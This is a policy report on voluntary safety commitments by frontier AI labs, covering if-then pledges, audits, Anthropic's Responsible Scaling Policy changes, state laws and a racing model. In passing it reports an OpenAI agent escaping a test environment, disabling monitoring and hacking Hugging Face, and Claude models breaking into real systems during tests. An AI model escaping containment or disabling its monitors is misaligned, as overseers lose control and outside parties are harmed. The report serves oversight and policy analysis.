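# Commitments frontier AI labs could make to reduce catastrophic risk

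## What a lab commitment is and when it reduces risk

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models among the most capable in existence, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab commitment is a lab's public promise about its own future conduct, specific enough that outsiders could tell if the lab broke it. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and governments have asked labs for dozens of such promises. Most of these requests aim to reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, or of people permanently losing control of AI systems.

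The dangers are misuse, loss of control, and the acceleration of AI research by AI itself. Misuse means someone gets a model's help with an attack they could not have managed alone, such as one with a biological weapon. Loss of control means AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody manages to stop them. In a limited case in July 2026, an OpenAI system escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The worry about acceleration is that AI systems will do the research that produces more capable AI systems (recursive self-improvement), and that capabilities will then advance faster than anyone can check them. Some people in the field want regulation against recursive self-improvement, according to Boise State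 Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Legislatures would normally deal with dangers of this size, but Congress has not yet passed a law on them, though most frontier labs have their headquarters in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills in early December 2026, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. States have acted sooner. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical incidents and publish safety frameworks (policies on which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it does when it finds them). New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*). The main federal instrument is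 an accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump in September 2026, and it is voluntary, according to the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

So companies' promises have taken the place of federal law for more than three years. The companies that made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023 intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", according to the text quoted in the forum post *Pulling out highlights from PDF of the voluntary commitments*.

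### Commitments, and things that look like them

Labs publish a good deal about the future that nobody could hold them to. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. That is a forecast, so he wouldn't be breaking a promise if it turned out to be wrong. In November 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson said the company expected to "deepen these relationships" with its outside assessors, which is a plan that OpenAI can change without breaking its word. Statements of values are harder to spot because they often appear right next to promises. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies "understand" that robust red-teaming (getting people to attack a model in order to find its failures) is essential for public confidence, which doesn't commit them to do anything. Two sentences later they make a loose promise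 when they commit to develop a red-teaming regime.

AI Lab Watch, a project by the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that tracks labs' safety practices, asks labs to explain their plans for various situations and to clearly distinguish those plans from binding commitments. This seems right, because a lab that blurs the two gets credit for making a commitment while remaining free to change its plans.

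Commitments differ in what sets them off and in who has to join:

- An unconditional commitment holds whatever happens. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured to date on safety research over the next four years.
- An if-then commitment starts to bind when a danger appears: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place or the lab delays its work. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) uses the example of a model that could help somebody build a weapon of mass destruction.
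- A conditional pledge starts to bind when rivals act. A lab might promise to stop training larger models once it has assurance that every other frontier lab will stop too. AI Lab Watch recommends this form for steps that would be costly and ineffective for one lab alone, and adds that the lab should explain how it could get the assurance.
- A joint commitment is one that several labs make together. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 sixteen companies signed the same text, which *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* discusses. It includes a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds they have set.

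These kinds of commitment overlap. The Seoul promise is joint because multiple labs signed it, and if-then because it commits them to act if certain conditions are met. It isn't a conditional pledge, because each lab remains bound even if another breaks its promise.

### Four questions to put to a promise

Whether a commitment reduces risk depends on more than how strict it sounds. Four questions do most of the sorting:

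- Would the lab have done it anyway?
- Can outsiders see a breach?
- What does a breach cost the lab?
- Which step towards catastrophe does the promise block?

A promise to do what the lab would do anyway has no direct effect, but it may have an indirect one. AI Lab Watch argues that announcing a good action makes the lab more likely to follow through and helps get other labs to do the same.

A promise with an exact number can still be hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI's 20% pledge sounds precise, but Stein-Perlman pointed out that outsiders don't know how much computing power it amounts to, and that with use growing exponentially, a fifth of the 2023 stock may be quite little by 2027. The bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) that companies promised the White House are easier to check because their terms are public. OpenAI's programme left out flaws in the models themselves, as Stein-Perlman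 told Transformer for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Other promises are so vague that outsiders can't tell whether they were made. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, wrote in a newsletter that some labs seemed not to be honouring agreements from an AI safety summit. MIRI (2024) then issued a correction, saying it was "highly uncertain" whether the labs had made specific commitments at all.

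The harm to a lab from breaking a commitment has mostly been reputational and fairly small. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at danger thresholds. Anthropic still came first in the institute's ranking, with a C+.

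That may be changing. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of assuring the public that it ran its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight" while missing signs that its agents had escaped. The state wants a court to order changes and to make OpenAI give up profits. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified. If the state wins, a false safety assurance will expose a lab to legal penalties even where no statute required the lab to give it. Labs might then give the public fewer assurances.

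Answering the last question requires explaining how the commitment would reduce risk. Catastrophic misuse, for example, requires a model with the necessary capability, safeguards that fail, and a person who exploits that failure. A commitment helps if it prevents one of these conditions or gives information to someone who can.

### A vague promise and a precise one

In 2023, companies promised that when red-teaming major public releases they would "give significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks, among others. They would largely have done this anyway. Two months before the first companies signed, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) described red-teaming as already common practice at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Outsiders also can't identify a breach to penalise, because no amount of attention is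 clearly too little to be "significant". And the commitments leave open how red-team results should affect the decision to release, as *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien) observed, so a company could find something alarming, release the model and still keep its word. A good numerical standard would have been hard to write in 2023, though, and the commitments document itself describes model evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry".

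AI Lab Watch wanted labs to promise to stop deploying a model once it had demonstrably tried to escape, and no lab had made that promise. A lab might do this without having promised to. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies point to their own voluntary pauses in testing and releasing models that fell short of safety standards. But a deployed model earns money, and competition gives a lab reason to keep selling it, so the promise would probably change behaviour in some cases. Customers can see whether a model is still on sale, but not whether it has tried to escape. The lab may not know either. OpenAI has said it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face. A known breach of the promise would be embarrassing and easy to report, and after the California suit it might also draw legal scrutiny.

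The precise promise blocks less than one would expect, because it keeps the lab from deploying a model to customers but still lets the lab use it internally. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test with a model OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so a promise about deployment to customers would not have applied. To cover that case, the promise would have to include the lab's own use of the model.

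### What Stein-Perlman asked for

AI Lab Watch listed three gaps, one of which was the missing escape promise. The other two were the lack of anything concrete on using external auditors and the lack of protection for whistleblowers. That protection would include a promise never to use non-disparagement agreements or otherwise discourage people from publishing their concerns, except where this would reveal trade secrets or dangerous information.

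Labs have since made the most progress on auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed up four outside assessors the next month, though *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Legislatures have made more progress than labs on protecting whistleblowers. Connecticut has passed protections, and federal bills are pending. No lab appears to have made an equivalent of the escape promise. Labs decided on the voluntary pauses of 2026 after the event, and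 they weakened their older promises to pause.

Stein-Perlman's longer list of actions, which LessWrong's *Frontier AI Companies* (2024) dates to 21 October 2024, covers what a responsible lab should do alone, even if that makes it somewhat less competitive. The most demanding item is securing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Stein-Perlman thought this was too costly to demand at once. The lab should instead be able to reach that level of security quickly, say within three months, before AI can massively speed up AI research, which he thought plausible as early as 2027. Doing so should take no more than perhaps $10 billion to implement and $10 billion a year after that, and should slow research by no more than perhaps 75%.

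Other items ask the lab to

- test whether its models could scheme, that is, act safe while quietly subverting safety measures, and be ready to control them if so;
- test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and give outside evaluators good access;
- present its risk assessments to external auditors, who would publish their own summaries, by the time AI can triple the pace of research;
- state publicly how bad the worst plausible outcome is and how likely it thinks that outcome is;
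- let staff discuss risks in public.

He was unsure whether two parts of the list, misuse prevention and the auditing of risk assessments, were worth doing if only one lab did them. He thought the benefit of auditing might be small in that case. Anthropic has nonetheless partly adopted auditing, since METR reviewed several of its risk reports in the year to October 2026.

Commenters on the list disagreed about transparency. One wanted much more of it, including capability forecasts, reports of dangerous capabilities to government and whistleblower channels. Another replied that a lab that knows it is responsible doesn't need to be open unilaterally, and that some kinds of openness have significant downsides. The first commenter answered that no existing lab had earned that much trust. This commenter thought that most disclosure takes little staff time, and that the main downside for a lab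 is that governments may regulate once they learn how worried people in the industry are.

Another participant doubted that regulation was the main downside. Telling one government body takes little time, but it could end with the state merging the labs into a national programme to advance capabilities faster. Enforceable whistleblower rules could lead to leaks, public talk of threats can hurt a lab's reputation, and outside inspectors may disagree with the lab about safety. The first commenter became less certain. Most of these downsides would hurt the lab without making anyone less safe. Leaks and a national programme are the exceptions, and they are reasons for a lab to be careful about what it discloses and to whom, more than reasons to stay silent.

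### What experts agreed on in 2023

Schuett and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), asked a wider group. In April and May 2023 they invited 92 experts from labs, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what labs should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of these, 51 replied. The average rating was 1.39, and respondents on average agreed with all 50 statements. These are the five best- and five worst-supported:

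| Best supported | Mean | Worst supported | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 | Notify other labs before deployment | 0.4 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | Don't deploy models far more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Commission third-party model audits | 1.8 | Let other labs' researchers scrutinise models before deployment | 0.7 |
| Restrict how people can use powerful models | 1.8 | Notify parties whom a model will harm | 0.9 |
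| Commission external red teams | 1.8 | Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.9 |

The items on the left are steps a lab can take with its own models whenever it chooses. Those on the right would require it to hold back a product or tell someone outside the lab before release. Pausing development when a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities scored 1.6 overall. Lab staff rated it lower (1.4) than everyone else did (1.9), though the difference was not statistically significant in this small sample.

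The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The statements were abstract and gave no dates, so a respondent could endorse an audit without saying what it should cover or whether it should happen this year. The GovAI team did not ask respondents for their reasons. It also chose the experts, and suspected that its selection was biased towards people it already knew. About half the respondents worked at labs, and they agreed more on average (1.54) than academics did (1.16). The survey is a good guide to what was uncontroversial in 2023, but it can't show which practices reduce risk.

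Much of the left-hand column has since become ordinary practice. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published policies on how they evaluate and mitigate severe risks by December 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use capability tests and red-teaming, though Kumari finds in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing remains in-house. In the right-hand column, notifying the state was one of the least popular ideas but is now close to policy. Hashim and colleagues describe government approval before release as, in effect, the Trump administration's current approach. The statement that labs should treat internal deployments like external ones, with a risk assessment beforehand, ranked 45th out of 50, but it looks different after the Hugging Face attack.

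At a workshop alongside the survey, 21 participants discussed what kept good practices from spreading. They named the incentive to race, labs' reluctance to give up profit unless others did the same, and antitrust law, which might bar labs from cooperating. They also named liability, because a lab's disclosures about its own risks could be used against it in court. This has now happened in California, where the attorney general's case cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had disabled monitoring.

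## What labs have promised and how far they kept it

Frontier labs have made three main rounds of promises to governments, in 2023, 2024 and 2026. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team their models, share information about risks with each other and with governments, guard the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what new models can and can't do, research societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change. None of these commitments requires a company to hold back a dangerous model.

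The promises also covered only some models. At first they applied only to models more powerful than any already on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders might never have released a model the promises covered. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the White House changed this in September 2023 to models more powerful than the company's own best. The change brought in the trailing companies, though each could still release a weaker, cheaper model that the promises didn't cover.

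The sixteen companies that signed commitments in Seoul in May 2024 went further by promising to decide in advance what would make them stop developing or deploying a model. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how the company would stay below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached them. Companies chose their own thresholds and could keep some commercially sensitive details private.

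Six of the sixteen signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) are missing from METR's December 2025 list of twelve companies with published frameworks. More than a third of the signatories therefore seem not to have published a framework about ten months after the deadline, and publication is the part of the promise that is easiest to check.

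The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is mostly about supervision. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These checks could alert people who have the power to stop a dangerous model, but the company still decides whether to stop it. It's too early to tell whether the signatories are keeping the accord, since the deadline for hiring auditors hasn't passed.

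### How an if-then commitment works

The Seoul signatories in effect promised to write if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explained it in his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment through the example of a model that could coach a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon.

The lab first chooses a threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. In this example, the model crosses it if its advice would give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In the notes, Karnofsky describes this person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field, and suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10%.

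Next the lab has to test whether a model is near the threshold. Ideally it would recruit people like this, give half of them the model, and see how many in each half succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, because it would involve making and releasing real weapons. Karnofsky describes several substitutes:

- People attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous pathogen.
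- A human expert plays the part of a future AI and advises novices over chat. Researchers then turn the novices' questions into an automated test for models.
- The model answers questions about chemistry and biology. This is by far the cheapest option, and in 2024 it was the most common.

The simpler tests use tasks that are deliberately easier than building a weapon. If a model fails them, it probably can't build one, and the lab can carry on. If a model passes, the lab has learned much less, because plenty of people can answer biology questions but couldn't build a weapon. So the tests work well while models are weak but become uninformative as models approach the threshold, which is when the lab most needs them. A model may also look weaker than it is because the testers prompted it badly, or stronger because it memorised similar questions in training. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer,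 so that the lab acts when tests suggest the threshold is near.

Once a model gets that close, the lab needs two kinds of safeguard. It has to stop users from getting the dangerous advice, for example by training the model to refuse and monitoring requests, and have a red team test whether these defenses hold. It also has to stop terrorists from stealing the weights, since anyone who has them can undo the refusal training. A lab that can't do both must not deploy the model or even store it, so in practice it has to pause development when it sees warning signs, before the dangerous model exists.

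The commitment is appealing partly because people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on it. Someone who thinks the capability is decades away expects the lab to pay only for some tests. The commitment also gives a lab a reason to hire security staff years before it needs them.

Karnofsky didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he thought regulation would eventually have to take over. He also worried that careful labs would pause while careless ones pulled ahead, so he suggested an escape clause that would let a lab stop following its commitments if someone who isn't following them is close to building a more capable model.

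### What the safety frameworks have in common

METR compared the twelve frameworks and counted how many contained each of nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks (of 12) |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the framework | 12 |
| A process for changing the framework | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
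| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for not deploying a model | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |

Every company has a way to change its framework, but a third have no conditions for halting development. The element that frameworks most often leave out is an effort to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Without that effort, a reassuring test result is weak evidence that the model is safe.

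Even where an element is present, it may not constrain the company much. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. When Karnofsky was writing, Google DeepMind's framework let the company respond to a model whose capabilities had outpaced its safeguards by either pausing or adding protocols, such as better tests. An outsider would struggle to show that either company had broken its commitment.

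The thresholds are somewhat firmer. For biological weapons, OpenAI considers how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Fixed baselines matter because if a lab compared each new model with its rivals' current ones, the extra help could look small every time, even as all the models became dangerous.

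METR found that the most common worries were biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. Loss of control is covered less consistently. Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver list it or something close to it, while Meta and G42 (an Emirati company) cover only cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. As of December 2025, a Meta model that tried to escape wouldn't have crossed any threshold in Meta's framework unless it was also good at hacking or helping to make such weapons.

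### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

The most thorough check on any of these rounds is Wang and colleagues' study of the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the White House text. A company got the point for an indicator only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed in 76% of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

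The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. These are the averages for each commitment:

| Commitment | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
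| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

The bottom row has two figures because the study gives Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another.

The 92% for labelling is inflated because half the companies didn't make models that produce audio or images, and most of those got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, still the best result in the study. But labelling has little to do with catastrophic risk, and companies scored badly on the two commitments that bear on it most directly, red-teaming and weight security. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for every kind of risk on the White House's list, and only those two showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

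The 53% measures how much evidence companies made public, not the share of promises they kept. They promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, so a company could keep every promise and still score badly. This is clearest for weight security, where describing defences in detail also helps attackers. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that at least one company disclosed something on each weight-security indicator, so the others could probably say more.

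The scores could also be too generous, because the researchers gave the point for any constructive step where the wording was vague. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to a forum on safety standards because they had joined the same government consortium.

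The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may have helped, but it seems at least as likely that the companies that joined already cared about safety or had large safety teams. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they did for each part of it and what they would have done anyway. Anthropic maintains a web page that lists its promises next to its actions, which is a step in this direction.

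In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave no lab better than a C+. They also looked at the promises to pause that four leading labs had weakened or dropped, which a study of the 2023 commitments couldn't capture. Anthropic's case is the best documented of the four.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first if-then policy of any lab, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version to contain this promise, describes it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptably low. The promise didn't depend on what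 anyone else did, but Anthropic could revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key promises if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

After a year the company reviewed its own record. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had

- finished one round of tests three days late;
- replaced some of the tests named in the policy without updating the policy;
- left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step;
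- failed, in one area, to design tests that would show danger six times ahead, meaning before a model had grown sixfold towards the threshold.

Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe. The three days hardly matter, but the missing sixfold margin is more serious because Anthropic had promised something it didn't know how to do. It admitted that its methods couldn't give a confident estimate of any such margin. In the new version, it dropped the figure and doubled the interval between tests to six months.

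Telling whether a model had crossed a threshold was harder. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. But it said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. One would expect this difficulty when the tests are easier than the real task. Anthropic had prepared for it by promising reports on the risk of sabotage for all its most capable new models, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

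Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The old standard, a strong argument that catastrophic risk is low, is now mostly an industry-wide recommendation. In the July revision of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

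Anthropic replaced its old promise with three new ones. It said it would keep at least its existing protections against people using its models for known chemical and biological weapons, publish a risk report every three to six months, and maintain a public roadmap of safety goals. It describes these as goals it will grade itself on, not as hard commitments.

A promise to delay survives in an appendix, but only for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research:

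| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| Clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs |
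| A rival adopts a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table doesn't cover the situation people worry about most, in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic promises no delay in that case, or for a model that could help design new biological weapons but couldn't automate AI research. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, and an April 2026 revision made it clearer that it remains free to do so. But it could always choose to pause, and the old policy was valuable because it sometimes barred the company from continuing.

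#### When does a model automate AI research?

The remaining promise to delay depends on this threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and looks likely to accelerate further. If a normal year makes training nine times more effective, through more computing power and better methods, a year at double speed brings two years' progress and makes training 81 times more effective (9 × 9).

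Anthropic narrowed this definition in July 2026. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research, but progress would otherwise have halved because chips are scarce or ideas are getting harder to find. Overall progress then stays level, so the model hasn't crossed the threshold under the July wording. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway acceleration, which a level trend doesn't show.

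In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If METR was comparing this with the pace Anthropic would have had without AI, that is the kind of doubling the July revision excludes. Anthropic's reasoning seems sound for detecting explosive progress, but it's less convincing for a safety trigger, because a lab that gets half its progress from its own models already relies on them heavily and has good reason to check whether they are sabotaging its work.

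#### The case for the change, and the reply

Anthropic mainly argues that catastrophic risk depends on all the developers together. If one lab pauses and the rest carry on, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace, and the lab that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It also came to think that listing specific controls for future models was too rigid, because nobody knows in advance which ones will be needed.

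Karnofsky's 2024 escape clause addressed the same worry with the opposite default. Under that clause, the promise to pause holds until there is reason to think a careless rival is about to pull ahead. Under version 3, it holds only once Anthropic has good evidence that no rival is close, or that all the close ones are careful. Labs know rather little about each other's unreleased models, so they will usually lack evidence either way. In that case, an escape clause would have kept Anthropic bound by its promise, while version 3 leaves it free to continue. The argument about careless rivals justifies some exception, but it doesn't explain why uncertainty should count in favour of continuing.

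Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed actions by Anthropic that he found hard to reconcile with its stated concern for safety, including its abandonment of unilateral promises to slow or stop. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei answered with his own list, which included Anthropic's support for California's AI safety law, its delay of a model called Mythos, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sacrificed a good deal by taking these steps, though he thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases.

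Amodei's list is decent evidence about Anthropic's motives. It's weaker evidence about what the company would do if pausing would mean losing its lead, which is the situation the old promise was meant to cover. His later actions leave the same uncertainty. On 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no safety incident had forced it to. He also said the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. No version of the policy required either step. But in the same post Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, so even a lab that wants to slow down chose a much shorter wait than it thinks best.

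#### What version 3 does better

Version 3 also has advantages. If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model partly on the grounds that rivals' models pose similar risks, it now has to publish that argument and its view of how its safeguards compare with its rivals'. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission, must also approve the risk report. The old policy had no such step because Anthropic wasn't supposed to rely on that argument.

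The roadmap has also produced some results. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties it had run between April and September. The result is specific and useful, but Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had met it.

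Anthropic replaced a demanding promise that it might have broken under pressure with several modest ones that it will probably keep. The new promises mostly produce information. That information helps if somebody else, such as a regulator, can act on it, but much less if only the people who produced it can stop a dangerous model.

### Promises that are now law

Regulators have acquired some of that ability. GovAI traces California's law, New York's law and the EU's AI Act partly to the labs' own safety frameworks. Karnofsky had hoped for this in 2024. He guessed then that governments might be ready to regulate in about two years, and California did so slightly sooner.

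Under California's law, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that explains, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and checks whether a model has reached them. Another pledge to publish a safety framework, like the one companies signed in Seoul, therefore adds nothing in California. A bare promise to report critical incidents also adds nothing, because the law already requires those reports. Illinois won't require audits until 2028, so a voluntary promise to hire an auditor would mainly make audits start sooner.

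The EU is more specific about thresholds. Under the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act, companies that sign must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. Without this rule, a lab whose model had passed every threshold in its framework would have no further threshold to test for.

The weak point in California's approach is that developers write the frameworks they have to obey. A lab that makes strict promises in its framework takes on legal risk that it could avoid by being vague. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy because, it says, the law defines catastrophic risk differently. Calvin complains that the compliance framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. If he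 is right, Anthropic's legally binding promises are less demanding than its voluntary ones.

A lab could close that gap by moving its stricter promises into the framework that California enforces. The lab would lose some flexibility, and the state could take it to court for ignoring its own threshold. Promises to pause would benefit most, because a lab is most tempted to break them when a model is valuable and a rival is close.

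The state laws may not last. Calvin objected to a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. He says it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. If Congress passed a similar bill, promises that now only repeat state law would matter again. A lab could promise now to keep meeting the state requirements even if Congress removes them.

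## Why racing weakens a commitment made by one lab

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause mainly because it couldn't count on its rivals to pause too. Every promise that one lab makes alone runs into this problem. Racing means developing faster, or with less care, than a lab would choose if its rivals weren't doing the same. The argument that many promises do little about it goes like this:

1. Labs cut corners on safety because they expect their rivals to keep going.
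2. A promise changes that only if it alters what a lab gains or loses by racing, what it believes its rivals will do, or how well labs can check on each other.
3. Many promises to test models or publish information do none of these things.
4. So those promises do little to stop labs from racing.

The evidence that competition drives the corner-cutting is mostly testimony. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition, Pacing the Frontier, saying that no lab can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories know the labs from the inside, but OpenAI's chief executive says his company helped shape the wording, and a lab has an interest in blaming its rivals for its own speed.

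Even if the argument about racing is right, it doesn't cover the risks labs take by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests partly because someone had misconfigured an outside firm's test environment and left it connected to the internet. A promise to check test environments would help prevent such mistakes, however hard the labs were racing.

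### Two labs and one prize

How much racing weakens a promise depends on the stakes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two labs are each deciding whether to pause or race for a prize worth 100. If only one races, it wins the whole prize; otherwise they split it. If there is a disaster, the prize is destroyed and each lab loses a further amount D. The chance of disaster is 5% if both pause, 15% if one races and 20% if both race.

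A lone racer therefore has an 85% chance of winning 100 and a 15% chance of losing D, which is worth 85 − 0.15D on average. Here is what a lab can expect in each case:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab pauses | 47.5 − 0.05D | −0.15D |
| Lab races | 85 − 0.15D | 40 − 0.20D |

Say D is 200. If the rival pauses, the lab gets 55 by racing and 37.5 by pausing. If the rival races, the lab gets 0 by racing and −30 by pausing. The lab does better by racing in either case, and so does its rival. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs race and get 0, though each would get 37.5 if both paused.

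Racing stops being worthwhile if D, the lab's loss from a disaster, is large enough. Against a rival that pauses, racing adds 37.5 to the lab's expected winnings and 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster, so it stops being worthwhile when D passes 375 (37.5 ÷ 0.10). Against a rival that races, racing adds 40 to expected winnings and 5 percentage points to the chance of disaster, so it remains worthwhile until D reaches 800 (40 ÷ 0.05).

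| Cost of disaster to each lab (D) | What each lab does |
| --- | --- |
| Below 375 | Races, whatever the other does |
| 375 to 800 | Pauses if it is sure the other will pause, and otherwise may race |
| Above 800 | Pauses, whatever the other does |

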